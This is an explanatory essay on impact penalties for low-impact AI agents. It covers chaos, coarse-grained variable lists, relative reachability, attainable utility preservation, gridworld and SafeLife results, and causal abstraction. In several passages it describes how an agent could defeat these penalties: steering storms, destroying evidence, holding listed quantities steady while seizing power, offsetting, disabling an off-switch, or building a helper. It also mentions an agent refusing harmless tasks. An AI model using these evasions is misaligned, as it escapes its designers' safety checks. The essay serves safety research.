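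The agent cannot run an ideal predictor, so it has to estimate what one would conclude. Subtracting μR as a penalty would punish subtle effects more than obvious ones. If a takeover would be obvious from a millionth of the data, while discreet car painting would show up only in a 40% sample, R is 0.000001 for the takeover and 0.4 for the painting. The designers would have to subtract something like μ(1 − R) instead.

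Even with that correction, an undetectable effect may still be harmful. A murder in Victorian London that left no record would count as having almost no impact, despite the grave harm to the victim. The measure also gives the agent a reason to destroy evidence. And if the ideal predictor were given the exact state of the world before the agent was switched on, it could calculate the weather that should have followed, and a few weather reports might then reveal that the agent had been switched on. The test is therefore useful only if the predictor's information about the past is imprecise enough for chaos to hide small disturbances.

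### Poison, storms and close elections

If only foreseeable effects count, an agent might seem free to release a poison as long as nobody can tell who will be hurt. Suppose about 10,000 people die each year in a city of a million, with a standard deviation of 100, and the agent releases a chemical that gives every resident an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year. Because the foreseeable effect on each person is so small, a penalty based on the largest effect on any individual would be tiny.

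But the expected number of deaths rises from 10,000 to 10,100, and the chance of more than 10,050 deaths rises from about 31% to about 69%. That is a foreseeable effect of 0.38, even though no doctor could tell which deaths the chemical caused. The definition therefore covers the poison if the designers include total deaths among the outcomes. It would not cover a chemical that, like the unsteered hurricane, changed who died but left the total and everyone's risk the same.

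The choice of outcomes also matters for storms. In another of Filan's test cases, an AI that has to cool a data centre can send hurricanes to industrial countries to stop them emitting greenhouse gases, without changing the total number of hurricanes. A penalty detects this attack if it measures hurricanes in each region, but not if it measures only the total.

This assumes that the penalty uses predictions as good as those the agent plans with. People usually hold each other responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* includes a contributor's worry that applying the same rule to an AI might encourage it to cause butterfly effects deliberately. If the agent plans with the same predictor that computes its penalty, a deliberate butterfly effect is foreseeable and is penalized. But if the agent plans with a better predictor,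 it could direct a storm that the penalty treats as chance. The contributor thought the easiest solution was to limit the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, but this would also make it less useful.

There are physical limits on how far ahead even a brilliant agent could plan a chain of effects. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) discusses the story of a boxed AI that says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, which starts a chain of events that ends in disaster. AI Impacts calls such plans ridiculous, because at some point the chain would run through something that no intelligence can predict. Similarly, no pinball player can predict where the ball will go after a few bounces. But these limits apply mostly to an agent that acts once and then waits. AI Impacts also notes that people can partly control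 the weather, such as by seeding clouds, and that doing this over a longer period would mean adjusting the inputs every day. An agent that keeps acting can correct its course, so it doesn't need to foresee the whole path.

A more basic difficulty is that the boundary depends on the predictor's skill. Suppose one predictor knows only that hurricanes are equally likely to strike any region. It sees no foreseeable effect when the robot paints a car. A perfect predictor knows that the hurricane will strike region 17 if the robot paints and region 43 if it does not. For region 17, it calculates

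|P(hit | X) − P(hit | ¬X)| = |1 − 0| = 1.

Almost every other action would also change the hurricane's path, so they would all have an effect of 1 and the penalty would be saturated again. Comparing forecasts works because the predictor lacks most details. Nobody will build a perfect predictor of next year's hurricanes, and the example with odd and even numbers shows how much knowledge even a slight edge would require. Over a few days, though, a very good predictor might foresee many accidental effects that a weaker one would miss. The penalty would then include those effects, even though the robot was moving exactly as before. An agent that foresaw such an effect might also try to cancel it, which could involve more interference than the original task.

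Elections have the same problem on a smaller scale. Armstrong and Levinstein describe their voter as unpredictable. Filan varies the example so that the voter, Charlie, holds the deciding vote and will vote for Alice if he eats apricots and for Bob if he eats biscuits. Without the AI he would eat apricots, but he would prefer biscuits, which are an ordinary breakfast. Filan reads Armstrong and Levinstein as wanting the AI to serve biscuits, but is not sure it should. An AI that may decide many close calls could have a great deal of influence over the world, even if luck might have decided each of them the same way. In a further variation, which Filan credits to Armstrong, the AI can make a "mega-breakfast" better than any other in existence, which would also change Charlie's vote. Filan's instinct is that the AI should make the normal breakfast, and this suggests to Filan that it should serve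 apricots in the first case too.

If the AI can predict Charlie's votes, the formula for foreseeable effects also favours apricots. The penalty for biscuits disappears only if the predictor is too weak to detect the connection, or if the designers make an exception for close elections.

### Did the butterfly cause the tornado?

The choice between comparing worlds and comparing forecasts reflects a disagreement about causation. On one view, a cause makes its effect more probable, while on another, an event is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. The two views usually agree, but philosophers have long studied exceptions such as a cock's crow, which makes an imminent sunrise more probable even though the sun would rise without it.

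Park argues that the butterfly is an exception of the opposite kind. The flap does not make the tornado more probable, so a theory based on raising probabilities implies that the flap did not cause it. But a tornado at a given place and time is very unlikely, and removing the flap in effect redraws the weather at random, so without the flap the tornado would very probably not have happened. A theory based on what would have happened otherwise can therefore imply that the flap caused the tornado, and that practically everything else that happened on Earth around the same time did too. Park concludes that the ordinary concept of causation is too vague to settle the question.

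*Does butterfly affect?* and a comment on it disagree in a similar way. The post proposes averaging over all the ways the world might have been, given the constant random noise in the atmosphere, and argues that a butterfly would typically make no difference above that noise. The commenter replies that the accepted test is to remove the butterfly and hold everything else fixed, and that by this test the butterfly can be a cause. In the commenter's view, the mistake is to single out the butterfly when countless other things would pass the same test.

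A designer who penalises only foreseeable effects has adopted the probability view to confine an agent. This is reasonable, but it hides a distinction that matters for safety. Park compares the butterfly with a man who sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down in Texas. The flap and the sneeze both leave the probability of the tornado unchanged, so both have a foreseeable effect of zero, but the sneeze does so because no possible version of it could have stopped the tornado. A zero penalty therefore doesn't show designers whether a system would be unaffected by anything the agent did, or whether it responds to everything and the agent lacks only the knowledge to use what may be enormous influence.

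Moral philosophers have faced the same problem in judging human actions. In 2000 James Lenman argued that we are clueless about most of the consequences of what we do. He imagined a bandit who spares the life of a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Hitler. Almost any act that affects who is born could have consequences on that scale, and Lenman considered this a serious problem for theories that judge acts by their consequences.

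Hilary Greaves answered in 2016 that many of these cases are harmless. Helping someone across a road might lead to a terrible dictator in a thousand years, but so might failing to help, and we have no reason to think one more likely than the other. The two possibilities cancel out when we calculate the expected consequences. She calls this simple cluelessness, and the unsteered hurricane is an example of it.

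Greaves thinks complex cluelessness is much harder to deal with. In these cases we have reasons to expect good long-term effects and reasons to expect bad ones, but no clear way to weigh them. For instance, giving people malaria nets saves lives, which affects population size and much else. No symmetry makes the unknown effects cancel.

For a low-impact agent, complex cluelessness means that the formula may not have a single correct value. Suppose the agent is considering a medical discovery that could make the public either more trusting of AI or more afraid of it. Without the discovery, the chance of strict new laws on AI within ten years is 50%. With it, reasonable forecasters could defend anything from 40% to 60%, so the foreseeable effect could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. The agent will still calculate a single number, and its decision may depend on arbitrary details of its world model.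 Armstrong and Levinstein's worry that news of an AI's success could affect economic policy is probably a case of this kind, since there is a lot of evidence about how people react to news, and it supports conflicting predictions.

### Predictors that miss the butterfly effect

The predictors in the examples so far have understood chaos, even when they were ignorant of the details. Many of the best weather forecasts now come from neural networks trained on records of past weather, and these can fail to reproduce it. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested one such network, Pangu-Weather. They compared forecasts whose starting conditions differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in atmospheric measurements. In a conventional model based on physics, the forecasts diverged very quickly at first, as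 Lorenz's argument predicts. In Pangu-Weather they did not, so anyone who relied on it would wrongly infer that the weather is predictable without limit.

Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test on six AI models of varied design. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid early growth. In others, small differences grew quickly, but only because of numerical noise, and for some models the result depended on the type of processor used. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Differences between the forecasts spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models did not reproduce well the rapid early growth of the smallest differences. Both teams' experiments started from a single date in June 2021, so they cover only a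 small sample of weather.

This hardly affects ordinary forecasting, because errors in measuring the atmosphere are still so large that the butterfly effect is negligible by comparison (Sidik, 2023, *AI meets its match*). But an impact penalty is supposed to measure the consequences of very small disturbances, and these models get those consequences wrong.

Suppose an agent's weather model has errors that double every three days, however small they are. The agent would conclude that a disturbance of one part in a billion needs 90 days to transform the weather, when in the real atmosphere about two weeks might be enough. This could lead it to two false beliefs:

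- It would think that its cooling fan had almost no effect on next month's weather. A penalty based on the distance between worlds would then appear to work, because the agent would not notice that it was saturated.
- It would think that, with good enough instruments, it could forecast a hurricane two months ahead. It might calculate that painting the cars raises the chance of a strike on region 17 from 1% to 90%, when the true figure is 1% either way. It could then refuse a harmless task, or interfere with a storm whose path it cannot predict.

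Better training would not necessarily correct this. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the defect to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained twelve networks with the same design on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Those trained on all the variables at every time step showed something like it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

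Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. The version with 24-hour time steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days but misses the butterfly effect. Small differences grow rapidly in the version with one-hour steps, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues avoid calling this growth the real butterfly effect because even the hourly data leave out a great deal.

A designer who chooses the most accurate forecaster may therefore get one that is wrong about how small disturbances grow. The forecaster is accurate partly because it describes the weather in coarse terms. So an agent that uses it will calculate its own impact in those terms too, even if nobody has decided that they are right for a boundary.

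## Coarse-grained variables as the boundary

Designers can also choose the coarse terms themselves instead of using a forecaster's. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest listing millions or even billions of varied quantities and treating two worlds as the same if they match on all of them. They call this "twenty billion questions". The list could include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. This is a form of coarse-graining, in which each cell contains every world with the same values, suitably rounded.

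The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

R = max over cells |P(cell | X) − P(cell | ¬X)|

As before, X means that the agent is switched on and ¬X that it is not. The formula would not work on exact worlds, because a world described down to the last atom either contains the running agent or does not, so one of its two probabilities is always zero. A cell can contain worlds of both kinds, so both of its probabilities can be nonzero.

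Nobody has to measure the quantities, because the agent estimates R from its world model. The definitions can also be imperfect. For example, designers could define the Shanghai closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry only noise, but the definition would still sort worlds into cells in the same way whether the agent was on or off. The designers have to leave out anything tied too closely to the agent, such as its own electricity use, which would differ between X and ¬X however harmlessly it behaved. The electricity use of the whole county is acceptable if the agent's share is too small to detect against normal variation.

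Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an agent already in control of the world could set all these quantities to whatever values it liked. A long and varied list is meant to stop an agent from gaining that control, since it could hardly do so without disturbing at least one of the quantities. They expect each new entry to make a harmful plan harder to find, because the plan has to satisfy all the constraints at once.

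### Why the choice of distance matters

A simple calculation shows that the formula can work against this hope. Suppose the list has 100 yes-or-no questions and that, without the agent, the answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. There are 2^100 cells, each with a probability of 2^-100. Now the agent considers a plan that settles ten of the answers in advance. This leaves 2^90 possible cells, each with a probability of 2^-90, so

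R = 2^-90 − 2^-100 ≈ 8 × 10^-28.

The agent has taken control of a tenth of the list, and the penalty has hardly moved from zero.

A common alternative is the total variation distance, which adds up the changes in all the cells and halves the result. For the same plan it is 1 − 2^-10, or about 0.999, out of a maximum of 1. A third option is to add up the changes in each question's probability of a yes.

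| Answers the plan settles | Largest change in any cell | Total variation distance | Sum over separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10^-31 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 8 × 10^-28 | 0.999 | 5 |
| 50 | 9 × 10^-16 | almost 1 | 25 |
| 90 | 0.001 | almost 1 | 45 |
| 100 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 50 |

With the maximum, adding questions can weaken the penalty. Each new unpredictable question that the plan doesn't affect splits every cell in two and halves R. The designers could compensate with a very large μ, but the right value would depend on how predictable the answers were. If the agent were already certain of 90 answers, settling the other ten would give an R of 0.999, and the very large μ would stop the agent from doing anything.

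The total variation distance has the opposite fault. It is already near its upper limit once the agent settles ten answers, so settling the other 90 adds only another 0.001. The sum over separate questions grows steadily, but it ignores connections between the answers. An agent that made all 100 answers depend on one coin toss would leave each at 50% and incur no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could work too, but they do not pick one.

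In Naiff and Goel's version, the answers are a list of numbers, and the measure is the expected size of the largest gap between the agent's list and the baseline list. This compares worlds instead of forecasts, so chaos can saturate it, because among billions of quantities some will end up far from their baseline values whatever the agent does.

### Objections to the list

Choosing the entries is a value judgement, and designers can't avoid it by listing the positions of large objects, such as mountains and planets. Naiff and Goel illustrate this with Armstrong's orbit imbalance problem, in which an AI realises that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance and that, within a billion years, the planets will be far from where they would otherwise have been. The AI can estimate these deviations, so counting only foreseeable effects doesn't exclude them. If effects are measured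 by mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial compared with these deviations.

Naiff and Goel partly answer this by arguing that the entries don't have to be things people care about. Few people may value the Moon for itself, but its disappearance would affect many things that people do value, so the Moon can stand in for them. The list can therefore be loose, and unnecessary entries often just make the agent more cautious. But if an entry changes enormously whatever the agent does, as in the orbits example, it can swamp the rest of the penalty, so designers also have to decide what to leave out.

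A second objection is that an agent could hold the listed quantities steady while changing everything else. Loose definitions make this easier: if "the Shanghai closing numbers" means the signal on a wire, the agent could send plausible numbers down the wire after the exchange had closed for good. The reply is that the agent would have to do something similar for every entry on the list, at some risk of failure, and that a capped task score leaves it little to gain. In the car-painting example, seizing the factories scored only 0.01 more than ordinary painting. But the formula does not penalize effort, so an agent confident enough that it can keep every entry steady would still have reason to try for the extra 0.01.

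Yudkowsky objects that the penalty rewards the agent for seizing power. Ordinary work has small effects on many of the entries, and a more powerful agent can cancel more of these effects, forcing the world back onto the coarse-grained path it would have followed without the agent. Weighting some entries more than others would not help.

Comparing forecasts answers the crudest version of this. Without the agent, next year's weather could fall into any of a vast number of cells. If the agent forced it into one of them, that cell's probability would rise from almost zero to almost one, and R would be large. But an agent with complete control could choose the cell by lottery, giving each the same chance it would have had without the agent. R would then be zero, while honest painting would shift a few probabilities and score slightly worse. To prevent this, the list would need entries describing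 the period when the agent is still gaining power, and the agent would have to be unable to keep their probabilities unchanged too.

### Interference and offsetting

Simulated agents in very simple worlds also try to push events back towards a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies this in gridworlds, small boards of squares where an agent moves one square at a time and learns from rewards by trial and error.

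In one gridworld, set in a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who will eat it. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a change, so the agent removes the dish. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, because the agent prevents something that would have happened without it.

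In another gridworld, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the baseline is the world in which the agent does nothing, the vase breaks there, and the agent then receives a penalty at every step while the real vase is whole. So the agent takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward, then puts the vase back and lets it break. This is called offsetting, where an agent undoes the effects of its own work. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to return the death rate to its previous level.

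The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems in these two worlds. At each step, the agent compares the effects of its action with what would happen if it did nothing at that step. The person eats the sushi either way, so the agent receives no penalty for that. It receives one penalty for moving the vase, and from then on the baseline includes the rescued vase.

This baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The agent therefore has to simulate staying idle for a while after its action, simulate the same after doing nothing, and compare the outcomes. Even with this correction, if a self-driving car would crash when the agent does nothing, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would spill it too.

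*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) describes a subtler failure. An agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it is going to close it. After that, the broken vase counts as the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door and leaves it open. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend returning to a baseline in which the agent was idle from the start. The vase is intact in that baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

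But that baseline also led the agent in the other gridworld to break the vase it had just saved. Naiff and Goel argue that some offsetting is desirable. For example, a robot fetching groceries should close the door behind it. They worry more about an agent that undoes old changes, because people may have made decisions that rely on those changes. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to the baseline, so distance from the baseline doesn't distinguish them. To tell them apart, the agent has to know which of its effects were the purpose of the task.

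### Measures that name no variables

Krakovna and colleagues also tried to avoid listing variables at all. Their measures look at which states of the world the agent could still bring about. The reachability of state y from state x is

reach(x → y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any course of action gives,

where N is the number of steps taken to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, this is simply the best available chance of ever getting there.

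An obvious penalty is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state s′ from the current state s, or 1 − reach(s → s′). But this takes its maximum value after any irreversible act, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability looks at every state instead:

R = average over all states y of max(reach(s′ → y) − reach(s → y), 0)

It measures how much harder it has become to reach states in general, compared with the baseline.

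This gives a higher penalty for more damage, but the increases soon become tiny. Suppose a robot in a room full of vases can break them but not mend them, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase rules out half of the possible combinations of whole and broken vases, so R is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking k gives 1 − 2^-k, the same expression as for the total variation distance. The tenth vase adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback, which would bring people's values back into the definition.

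Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. With ∅ as the null action,

R = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

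The designers do not know the correct goal, or they would give it to the agent. But spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and the correct goal is probably one of these. So an agent that stays able to pursue many goals may also stay able to pursue the correct one.

The penalty still depends on which goals the designers include. If they include a separate goal of keeping each of n vases whole, the penalty for breaking k of them is k/n, and breaking the tenth vase adds as much to the penalty as breaking the first.

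The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve hardly any goals, so disabling its off-switch greatly increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Penalizing gains also discourages the agent from accumulating power, although it might be able to avoid the penalty by building a helper.

The future-tasks approach of 2020 turns the penalty into a bonus for leaving later tasks possible. It picks a later task at random, such as reaching a certain state, and imagines two agents attempting it. One starts from the actual state and needs N steps, while the other starts from the state that idleness would have produced and needs N′ steps. The bonus depends on the slower of the two:

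γ^max(N, N′)

If γ is 0.9 and the actual agent needs 5 steps to complete a later task while the idle one needs 10, the bonus is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The bonus would be the same if both needed 10, so the agent gains nothing by making tasks easier than they would have been by default. A later task that involves the eaten sushi is impossible from the idle state and gives no bonus, so the agent has no reason to take the dish.

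Krakovna and colleagues say an agent has an interference incentive if, with the reward for the current task removed, it could do better by departing from the baseline policy. They prove that their bonus creates no such incentive in deterministic worlds. In those worlds, the bonus also produces the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline.

### Tests in gridworlds

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared combinations of baselines and measures, and in two of their test worlds a badly designed penalty was worse than none. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and scored it from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired one. The agents never saw this score. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, but agents that used the starting-state baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0. In the vase world, an agent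 with no penalty scored 0.98, but one that used the idle-from-the-start baseline with discounted relative reachability scored 0.

In a third gridworld, the agent has to move a box that is in its way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. Agents with no penalty took that route. So did agents penalised for being unable to return to the baseline state, because an exact return was impossible whichever way they pushed the box. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility took a slightly longer route and left the box where they could still move it. Both measures did well in all three worlds when combined with the stepwise baseline.

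These successes depended on tuning. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. The results show that a good weight existed in these worlds, but designers of a real agent would not have a hidden score to help them choose it.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds. The agent should avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, breaking a vase it has rescued, and stopping a pallet that is on its way to someone. They varied one design choice at a time, with these results:

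| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, idle from the start | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, idle from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
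| Attainable utility, stepwise, gains and losses | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough. They take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Otherwise, they would have expected to need an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble "avoid side effects".

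The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version without the model failed the off-switch test because it compared only single steps, so it was penalized too little for avoiding a shutdown still two steps away. The weight μ also had a strict upper limit. Finishing the task ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, which gave an R of 1. The task was worth 1 point, so finishing earned the agent a total of 1 − μ, and it never finished if μ was above 1. Turner and colleagues used 0.67.

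The 2020 tests of future tasks included a puzzle in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. Agents without the bonus pushed two boxes into irreversible positions in the two-box version and three in the three-box version. Calculating the bonus exactly prevented this completely with two boxes but ran out of memory with three. A neural network that estimated the bonus could run on both versions, but agents using its estimates still caused an average of 0.53 side effects per episode with two boxes and 1.04 with three.

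### SafeLife

Gridworlds like these each have dozens of states and one possible side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. A SafeLife agent earns rewards for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red ones, but nothing for leaving green patterns alone. It can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it. *SafeLife 1.0* concluded that reachability and attainable-utility measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

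In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried to avoid side effects using a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress what the agent had seen into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to maximize that number. Nobody chose what the number would represent. The agent next learned how well it could pursue this goal, then trained on its real task with a penalty for changing that ability. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked without the agent.

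The results, relative to ordinary training without a penalty, varied a good deal:

- In the task with random sources of new yellow cells, the agent caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward.
- In an easy building task with no random sources, it caused 28% of the side effects.
- In a version with more green cells, it caused 63% and earned less reward.
- In the task of removing red cells, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects.

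A cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting state, led to fewer side effects in the removal task and in the version with more green cells, where nothing changed on its own. In the world with random new cells, the agent usually wandered without earning any reward under this penalty, as one would expect when a changing world is compared with its starting state.

Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal worked. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because destroying a pattern reduces the agent's ability to pursue many goals, so the loss will show up in almost any of them. But using four or eight goals did not bring the improvement they expected from their gridworld results, and they could not explain why. As they increased the weight of the penalty, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

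### Tests since 2025

Researchers still use these measures. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that is penalized for the average loss in several attainable values, measured against the stepwise baseline. The penalty counts only losses, a design that failed Turner and colleagues' off-switch test.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language models and tested it on text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. These scores replaced the Q-values, so the penalty was the total difference between an action's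 scores and those of a baseline action. The games have no null action, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations.

The weight changed during play. If ℓ measures the avoidable violations in the latest move, α is the violation rate that the designers will tolerate and η sets the speed of adjustment, then

new μ = old μ + η(ℓ − α).

In one game, a target of 10% reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, the same target reduced violations from 30% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward.

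Overman and Bayati also compared their adjustable weight with a fixed one in a gridworld where the agent should avoid harming animals, which are more common in summer. The agent caused harm on about 23% of steps with either weight, but it earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one.

This is a practical way to find μ, but it works by letting violations happen and learning from them. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. An agent that had taken over the world would not give its designers a chance to raise the weight. Oddly, using the absolute difference also penalizes an action if the smaller models consider it more honest than the baseline.

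Other recent tests measure side effects without an impact formula. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when a coding agent completes a harmless task but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked each action against what the user had authorised. Unauthorised side effects occurred in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% for tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% for the others. Many of these errors, such as contacting the wrong person, would hardly change the probability of any cell in a list of air pressures and share prices.

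## Causal abstraction: when a coarse model is right about interventions

The coarse variables that designers choose by hand may not be enough to predict what an action will do. Two actions may change those variables in the same way at first but later lead to very different results, because they differ in some detail that the variables leave out. The theory of causal abstraction provides a test of whether a coarse model and a detailed model predict the same results when somebody intervenes.

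### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that say how each one depends on the others. Take a paint shop with three variables: the amount of paint sprayed per hour (S), the level of solvent in the air (V), and the state of an alarm (A). The equations are

S = the rate the operator chooses

V = 2S + U

A = on if V is above 5, and off otherwise

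where U is solvent that drifts in from the workshop next door. The operator's choice and U are background variables, whose values come from outside the model. A full set of background values is called a context. If the operator chooses 3 and U is 1, then V is 7 and the alarm sounds.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. If a robot cuts the alarm's wire, the third equation becomes A = off, and V is still 7. If the robot pumps the solvent out of the room, the second equation becomes V = 0, the alarm stops, and S is still 3. A visitor who hears no alarm can normally infer that V is at most 5, but not if the robot has cut the wire. Statistics on how often the alarm and the solvent occur together would not reveal this difference, so the theory compares models by their interventions.

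### Two routes to the same answer

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, start from a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues published in 2017, called an exact transformation. It connects a detailed model to a coarse one with two maps. The first, τ, summarises each detailed state as a coarse state. The second, ω, translates each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. There are then two ways to predict the coarse result of an intervention i:

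- carry out i in the detailed model, then summarise the outcome with τ;
- translate i with ω, then carry out the translated intervention in the coarse model.

The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if both routes give the same probabilities for every allowed intervention:

τ(P_detailed after i) = P_coarse after ω(i)

In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 people vote on a proposition, and the campaign for it can air either or both of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and each advertisement affects everyone in a group the same way. The coarse model keeps only the three group totals and the outcome, and it correctly predicts the effect of the advertisements. But it has no intervention that matches bribing a single voter, because the bribe fixes one vote in a group's total and leaves the other 32 free. The coarse model meets the definition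 of an abstraction only because the allowed interventions exclude bribes.

A short list of allowed interventions makes the definition too easy to satisfy. If two unrelated models each have only one possible context, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, then each model is an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern also show that a free choice of ω can hide real differences, such as whether one variable causes another or the two are independent.

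They therefore propose a stricter relation, τ-abstraction, with three conditions:

1. Every coarse state summarises at least one detailed state.
2. The two routes agree in every context, and not just in their overall probabilities.
3. The designer no longer chooses ω, because τ determines it. To translate an intervention, take all the detailed states that are compatible with it and summarise them. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states compatible with some coarse intervention, that is the translation. Otherwise the intervention has none.

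In a *strong* abstraction, every coarse intervention must also have a detailed counterpart. For every detailed intervention that has a translation, running the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same outcome as running the coarse model with the translated intervention. A *constructive* abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of detailed variables. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most useful in practice.

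### Summaries that fail

Beckers and Halpern give an example in which an intervention changes an object's energy but translates as doing nothing in the coarse model. The detailed model describes the object by its mass m, velocity v and height h. The coarse model has only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Suppose someone sets only the mass, to 2. An object with a mass of 2 can have any combination of energies, given a suitable velocity and height, so the intervention translates as doing nothing. But if the mass was 1 before, both energies double. The energy model is therefore not a strong abstraction. It is still a τ-abstraction if the only interventions allowed, apart from doing nothing, set all three detailed variables at once.

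In another example, the variables overlap. A square of 100 by 100 pixels has one coarse variable for the number of black pixels in its upper half and another for the number in its left half. Setting the first to 5,000 makes the whole upper half black, including the quarter of the square it shares with the left half, so the second can't be lower than 2,500. If one of these variables belonged to an agent's task and the other did not, no action could be purely on the task side.

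Total cholesterol is the standard case of an ambiguous intervention. It is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give a simplified version in which LDL and HDL vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, and

heart disease = 2 × LDL − HDL + noise.

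A researcher who sees only the total finds that heart disease rises by ½, on average, for each extra unit of cholesterol. A coarse model with this slope fits the observational data perfectly. But the result of raising the total by one unit depends on how someone does it:

| Way of raising total cholesterol by 1 | Coarse prediction | Actual change in heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 1 | ½ | 2 |
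| Raise HDL by 1 | ½ | −1 |
| Raise each by ½ | ½ | ½ |

The coarse model is right about the third action and wrong about the other two. It would be right about all three if LDL and HDL had the same effect. Beckers and Halpern review a more general example from Rubenstein and colleagues, a linear model in which a set of causes can be averaged because each has the same total effect on the outcomes.

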